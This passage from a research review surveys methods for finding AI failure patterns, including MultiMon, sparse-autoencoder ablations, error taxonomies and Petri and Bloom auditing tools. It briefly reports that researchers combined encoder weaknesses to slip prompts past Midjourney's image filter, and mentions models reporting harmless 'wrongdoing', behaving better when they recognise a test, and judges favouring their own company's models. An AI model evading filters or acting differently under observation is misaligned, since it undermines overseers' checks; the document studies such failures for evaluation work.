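4. Generate new inputs from the description. If it is accurate, these inputs should cause the error much more often than ordinary ones do.

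5. Rank the patterns by harm as well as frequency. A rare error that deletes files may matter more than a common one that misplaces a comma.

A description of an error pattern is most useful when it refers to something other than the error itself. "Answers with the wrong total" fits only failures, but it doesn't help predict when the next one will occur.

Earlier methods did some of this for classifiers. *Domino* (2022) looks for groups of images on which a classifier does unusually badly. It represents images and text in the same numerical form, so it can also describe each group in words. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) compares two collections of text in two stages. A language model first proposes possible differences between them, based on a sample and the researcher's goal. A language model then checks how well each proposal holds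 on the data.

### Testing many descriptions at once

The third step needs care because a description can identify questions with a high error rate but cover only a small share of the errors. Suppose an assistant answers 10,000 scheduling questions and gets 600 (6%) wrong. A language model suggests that the assistant has trouble with questions involving two time zones. The assistant got 80 of the 400 such questions wrong, compared with the 24 we would expect at the overall error rate. But those 80 are only 13% of all the errors, so fixing the time-zone problem would leave most of the errors.

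A gap that large would almost never occur by chance, but the evidence from smaller groups is less clear. Suppose another description fits 50 questions, and the assistant got seven of them wrong when we would expect three. A random group of 50 would contain at least seven errors about 2.9% of the time. That is below the usual 5% threshold and would be fair evidence if nobody had tested any other description. But if the language model had proposed 200 descriptions that each fit 50 questions, and none had anything to do with the errors, we would still expect about six to look at least this good.

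One remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/200 = 0.00025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm among the 200 tests below about 5%. But a group of 50 would then need 11 errors to pass instead of seven, so the remedy also discards some real but modest patterns.

A stricter threshold isn't enough if the language model wrote its descriptions after reading the same failures, because the descriptions may fit chance patterns in that sample. The researcher can avoid this by holding some data back. For example, the language model might see 5,000 of the outputs, and the researcher might test only its ten most promising descriptions on the other 5,000, with a threshold of 0.05/10 = 0.005. The error rate in the held-out half is also a better estimate of how serious the problem is, because the descriptions that look strongest in the first half usually look that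 way partly by chance.

### Sentences that an encoder confuses

A year after Jones and Steinhardt called for intrinsic methods, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) presented one called MultiMon in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*. They applied it to CLIP, a model whose text encoder turns a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. Many image and video generators start from this embedding. If two sentences with different meanings have almost the same embedding, such a generator can't distinguish them and will get at least one wrong.

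Tong and colleagues could therefore look for failures without an answer key and without generating any images. They compared every pair of sentences within each of two large collections and kept the pairs whose CLIP embeddings were very similar but whose embeddings from another encoder, DistilRoBERTa, were not. An example is "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups." One collection yielded about 34,000 pairs and the other more than two million.

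When given the 150 sentence pairs that CLIP rated most similar and asked what kinds of difference CLIP was missing, GPT-4 named 14, including negation, quantity, position and who does what to whom. Claude v1.3 named 11 and GPT-3.5 named eight. The results also depended on the source of the sentences. One collection revealed confusion about time but not exact numbers, and the other did the reverse.

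GPT-4 then wrote 82 new pairs from each description. For 12 of the 14 descriptions, at least half of the new pairs had nearly identical CLIP embeddings, and for seven, at least three-quarters did. The language models might have read about CLIP's weaknesses during training, so the researchers also asked them for likely failures without showing them any pairs. This produced only two of the 14 patterns, and new pairs written from those descriptions succeeded 29.3% of the time on average. Most of the useful information had therefore come from the collected failures.

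Two of the researchers also judged generated images, because similar embeddings do not guarantee a wrong picture. They compared 100 MultiMon pairs with 100 pairs that the same procedure produced from random sentences, assigning each pair to one of four image generators. They judged the images without knowing which method had produced the pair. At least one image was wrong for 80% of the MultiMon pairs and 20% of the others. Having GPT-4 write sentences in this way therefore does not by itself explain the MultiMon failure rate.

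The errors also appeared in programs that do not use CLIP's text encoder. On 27 prompts taken from the figures in the paper's first version, DeepFloyd failed 70.8% of the time and DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released after that version appeared, failed 69.3%. These rates are probably higher than a random sample of MultiMon's prompts would give, since researchers tend to choose clear failures for their figures. The researchers also repeated the whole procedure on T5, DeepFloyd's encoder, and found eight patterns. One was confusion about ambiguous pronouns, which had not been a problem for CLIP, so the search is worth repeating on each new system even when many known failures carry over.

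The same descriptions can help an attacker. Tong and colleagues combined two of the patterns to write prompts that got past the Midjourney image generator's filter for disturbing pictures. This took them less than ten minutes, and they sent the company their results before publishing. All of these generators are now old, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current ones.

### Tracing an error to features inside the model

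A description such as "ignores negation" can help researchers recognise when a model fails, but not which part of it is responsible. Looking at single units often doesn't help, because one unit may respond to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of features, with only a few active at a time. People can often recognise what a feature responds to, such as female names.

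To test whether certain features cause an error, a researcher subtracts their contribution and lets the rest of the model run:

h′ = h − Σ_{i ∈ S} fᵢ dᵢ

Here h is the layer's activation, S is the set of suspected features, fᵢ is how active feature i is, and dᵢ is the direction it adds to the activation. If the error disappears, the features probably contributed to it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) also removes an equal number of random features as a control, because removing any set of features that size might change a model's answer.

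*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) used this approach on a classifier that was meant to predict people's professions from their biographies but relied partly on their gender. Some of the features that most influenced its answers responded to words about medicine or academia, while others responded to "he" or to female names. A person could read through the features and remove the ones that should have been irrelevant. This was difficult to do with individual neurons because their activity had no clear interpretation.

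Removing the features made the classifier depend less on gender. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment and found that this step produced a larger improvement than any other in the method. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) reports that removing features made biased classifiers more accurate on both language models it tested. The researchers already knew about the bias in these cases. Finding an unknown cause this way would be harder, because nobody would know beforehand which features should be irrelevant.

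Some failures respond to strengthening features instead. *Med-SegLens* (2026) examined a network that outlines tumours in brain scans, taking the 60 worst results from each of three sets of scans. Amplifying the most active features restored performance in 70.6% of these cases for adults, 60.0% for children and 63.3% for patients in sub-Saharan Africa. The repair is useful, but it is weak evidence about what caused the failures, because amplifying many features at once might just make the network more likely to mark tissue as diseased.

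Removing a feature can also leave a model's predictions unchanged. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) removed eight features from an aircraft classifier, one at a time, and the predicted class never changed. The evidence for each class seemed to be spread over several features.

Another difficulty is that the features themselves may depend on the training run. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders twice on the same activations. On average, 47 of the 50 features ranked most important in one run had no match in the other, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. They trace this to extremely large activations along a single direction, which each run splits into features differently. When they handled that direction separately, the share of top features that matched rose from 4–39.5%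 to 73–99.5% in the affected models.

Anyone who blames an error on a feature should therefore train a second autoencoder and check whether removing the matching feature has the same effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) makes this comparison and also tests combinations of features, in case one feature has split into several. A match passes its test if the effect is in the same direction and at least half as large as the original.

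Researchers can also use a model's internals to predict errors without explaining them. *FailSAE* (2026) predicts whether a model that answers questions about images will fail. Using 300 of 49,152 features, its predictions were correct 88.1%, 76.8% and 73.0% of the time on three datasets, and using all the features was slightly worse. Such figures mean little without the model's failure rate, since always predicting success would be 80% accurate for a model that succeeds 80% of the time.

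Prediction alone does not require sparse features. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a comparison over 113 datasets in which classifiers using sparse features did no better on average than those using ordinary activations. It also cites a study that used activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict which competition problems a reasoning model would solve. Sparse features are useful because a person can read them and form a hypothesis.

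### Tools that classify failures

Most automatic tools work on outputs rather than internals. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) analysed about 7,000 failures from 83 models on 35 datasets. For each failure, a language model compared the wrong answer with a reference answer and any correct answers from other models, then named the first major mistake. The researchers used further prompts to merge these labels into 17 categories and assign each failure to one.

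The second most common category of error was leaving out something the question asked for, which Ashury-Tahan and colleagues say researchers have seldom studied. They also found that about 44% of the errors on three difficult reasoning benchmarks had little to do with reasoning and came from slips such as miscounting.

The categories covered 95.2% of the failures. To measure accuracy, the researchers had another model choose whether the assigned category or a random alternative fitted better. It chose the assigned one 92% of the time. This does not mean that 92% of the labels were correct, because guessing would score 50% and a random alternative is often obviously wrong. For example, "incomplete reasoning" is much easier to tell from "unit conversion error" than from "missing required element".

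A stricter test gave a much worse result. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, studied a kind of failure in which a model notices an important detail in a maths problem and then drops or misuses it. An inspector, Claude Sonnet 5, looked for this and other kinds of failure in 12 models' answers to problems in 11 languages. Beesetty then gave 179 of the answers to native speakers and to two other models. The table shows their agreement with the inspector, measured by Cohen's kappa, the statistic used to calculate error consistency.

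| Compared with the inspector | Was the answer right? | Did the model drop a detail it had noticed? |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.932 | 0.093 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.917 | 0.348 |
| Qwen2.5-32b | 0.854 | 0.049 |

The category was clear enough for people to apply somewhat consistently. When a second native speaker rated the answers in each language, the two raters' agreement was 0.659 on the cases they could decide. Most of the trouble came from the inspector's instructions. When the same model received the same wording as the raters, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636.

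Beesetty also found that 50.1% of the failures fitted more than one category. The program checked the categories in a fixed order and kept the first that fitted, so the order largely determined how failures were classified. Across the six possible orders, the share of failures classified as a dropped detail ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%. Swapping the order of two checks changed the most common category for 11 of the 12 models.

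Tracing the disagreements revealed a fault in the test. Two translations of one problem had lost an essential clause, so the reference answer no longer matched the question, and the inspector labeled the mismatch as faulty reasoning by the models. Users of such a tool can look for similar problems with little effort by reporting how often categories overlap, changing their order, having independent people label a sample, and reading the items on which people and the tool consistently disagree.

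Two models can find similar proportions of each error type while disagreeing about individual cases. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over documents, replaced the model that writes its critiques and found a similar distribution of errors. Among errors in how the reasoning used the documents, unsupported claims made up 39.5% with one model and 42.5% with the other. This is some evidence that the categories are reliable, but the two models could have labelled different steps.

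### Locating the mistake in a long task

Failures are harder to classify when they are somewhere in a long record. In a multi-agent system, several models pass work to one another, and an early mistake may not cause visible problems until much later. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the failing step as the earliest one whose error makes the system fail.

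*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested whether language models could identify the agent and step responsible for a failure, using expert-annotated failures from 127 systems. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent but only 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than chance. The methods did better when their results were combined across many failures. For hand-built systems, they all correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error, even though they were often wrong about individual failures.

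Such a tool may therefore be good enough to suggest where to look first, as long as its mistakes mostly cancel out. They didn't in Beesetty's study, where the inspector found dropped details 1.81 times as often as native speakers did.

Models have the most difficulty sorting errors into detailed categories. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), models were unreliable at labelling whole debates, especially on specific errors, although they sometimes recognised broad kinds. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a system failed to answer a question and explained that its tools couldn't find the information. One judge classed this as an empty answer and another as a factual error. People can do considerably better with a carefully developed list of categories. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a list of 14 kinds of failure, on which expert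 annotators reached a kappa of 0.88.

### Tools that search for failures

Other tools create situations where a model might fail. With Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language, and an "auditor" model plays the user and invents the tools and documents the scenario needs. A judge model then scores the conversation for behaviour such as deception. In a pilot, Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 models. It used five models as both auditors and judges to reduce the influence of any one judge, but still found slight evidence that some judges scored models from their own company more favourably.

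The pilot found an error that a person might not have thought to test for. Models sometimes tried to report wrongdoing by their employer when the supposed offence was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models were partly responding to the story's narrative pattern instead of judging whether anyone had done harm. To follow up, its researchers varied the scenarios one factor at a time, as they would have to test a hypothesis borrowed from psychology.

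Petri still relies on people for most of its ideas. Anthropic found that current models were good at producing variants of a scenario but not especially good at inventing one from scratch, so a hypothesis from a reference system could be a useful starting point. Petri's scores are more informative for comparing models than as absolute rates, because many scenarios were never meant to provoke the behaviour being scored. Anthropic also advises users to check the judge's scores against their own reading of a small set of conversations.

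Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. A model may behave better when it recognises that a scenario is artificial, as the blackmail test showed. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make this less likely, along with 70 new scenarios.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is a more focused tool. The researcher chooses one behaviour, and Bloom generates scenarios and estimates how often the behaviour occurs and how severe it is, which helps with ranking by harm. Gupta and colleagues report that Bloom's scores correlate strongly with their own labels and reliably separate ordinary models from ones made to misbehave. Separating the models is the easier of these two tests, since a model made to misbehave will often do so conspicuously.

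*ProbeLLM* (2026) searches for wrong answers and groups them. Models with higher error rates had more groups (a correlation of 0.864), and the paper takes this as a sign that they fail in more varied ways. But a larger collection of errors will usually form more groups even if the errors are no more varied. Grouping an equal number of failures from each model would test whether models with higher error rates do fail in more varied ways.

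### Errors that these searches can miss

In every search of this kind, someone must decide what counts as an error. If errors are defined as failed tests, a program that passes is never counted as a failure, even if it deletes a file that the tests don't cover. Reasonable people may disagree about broader judgements, as Anthropic acknowledges for "misaligned behavior", the most general category that Petri's judge uses.

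The choice of categories also depends partly on their purpose. A developer might group errors by how to fix them, and a user by how much damage they do. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), which builds a separate list of failures for each system, states that there is no true list to discover. Either grouping should be judged by whether its descriptions hold on new cases.

Descriptions also have to use human concepts. The faint image patterns that mislead classifiers have no everyday names, so a language model asked to describe the resulting errors might give a familiar but wrong description, such as "blurry pictures of cats". Generating new inputs from the description can help expose the mistake, because the classifier should rarely fail on them if the description is wrong. But this can't supply the missing concept, and the errors may remain unexplained. Sparse features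 can isolate a pattern that nobody has named, but a person still has to recognise what the feature responds to before writing a test.

Finally, a judge may share the target model's blind spot, since language models tend to make the same mistakes. MultiMon has a similar problem, although its first step uses no language model as a judge. It discards any pair of sentences that DistilRoBERTa also treats as similar, so it can't find a difference that both encoders miss. Researchers can estimate how much a judge overlooks by planting known errors and counting how many it finds, but the estimate covers only the kinds of error they thought to plant.
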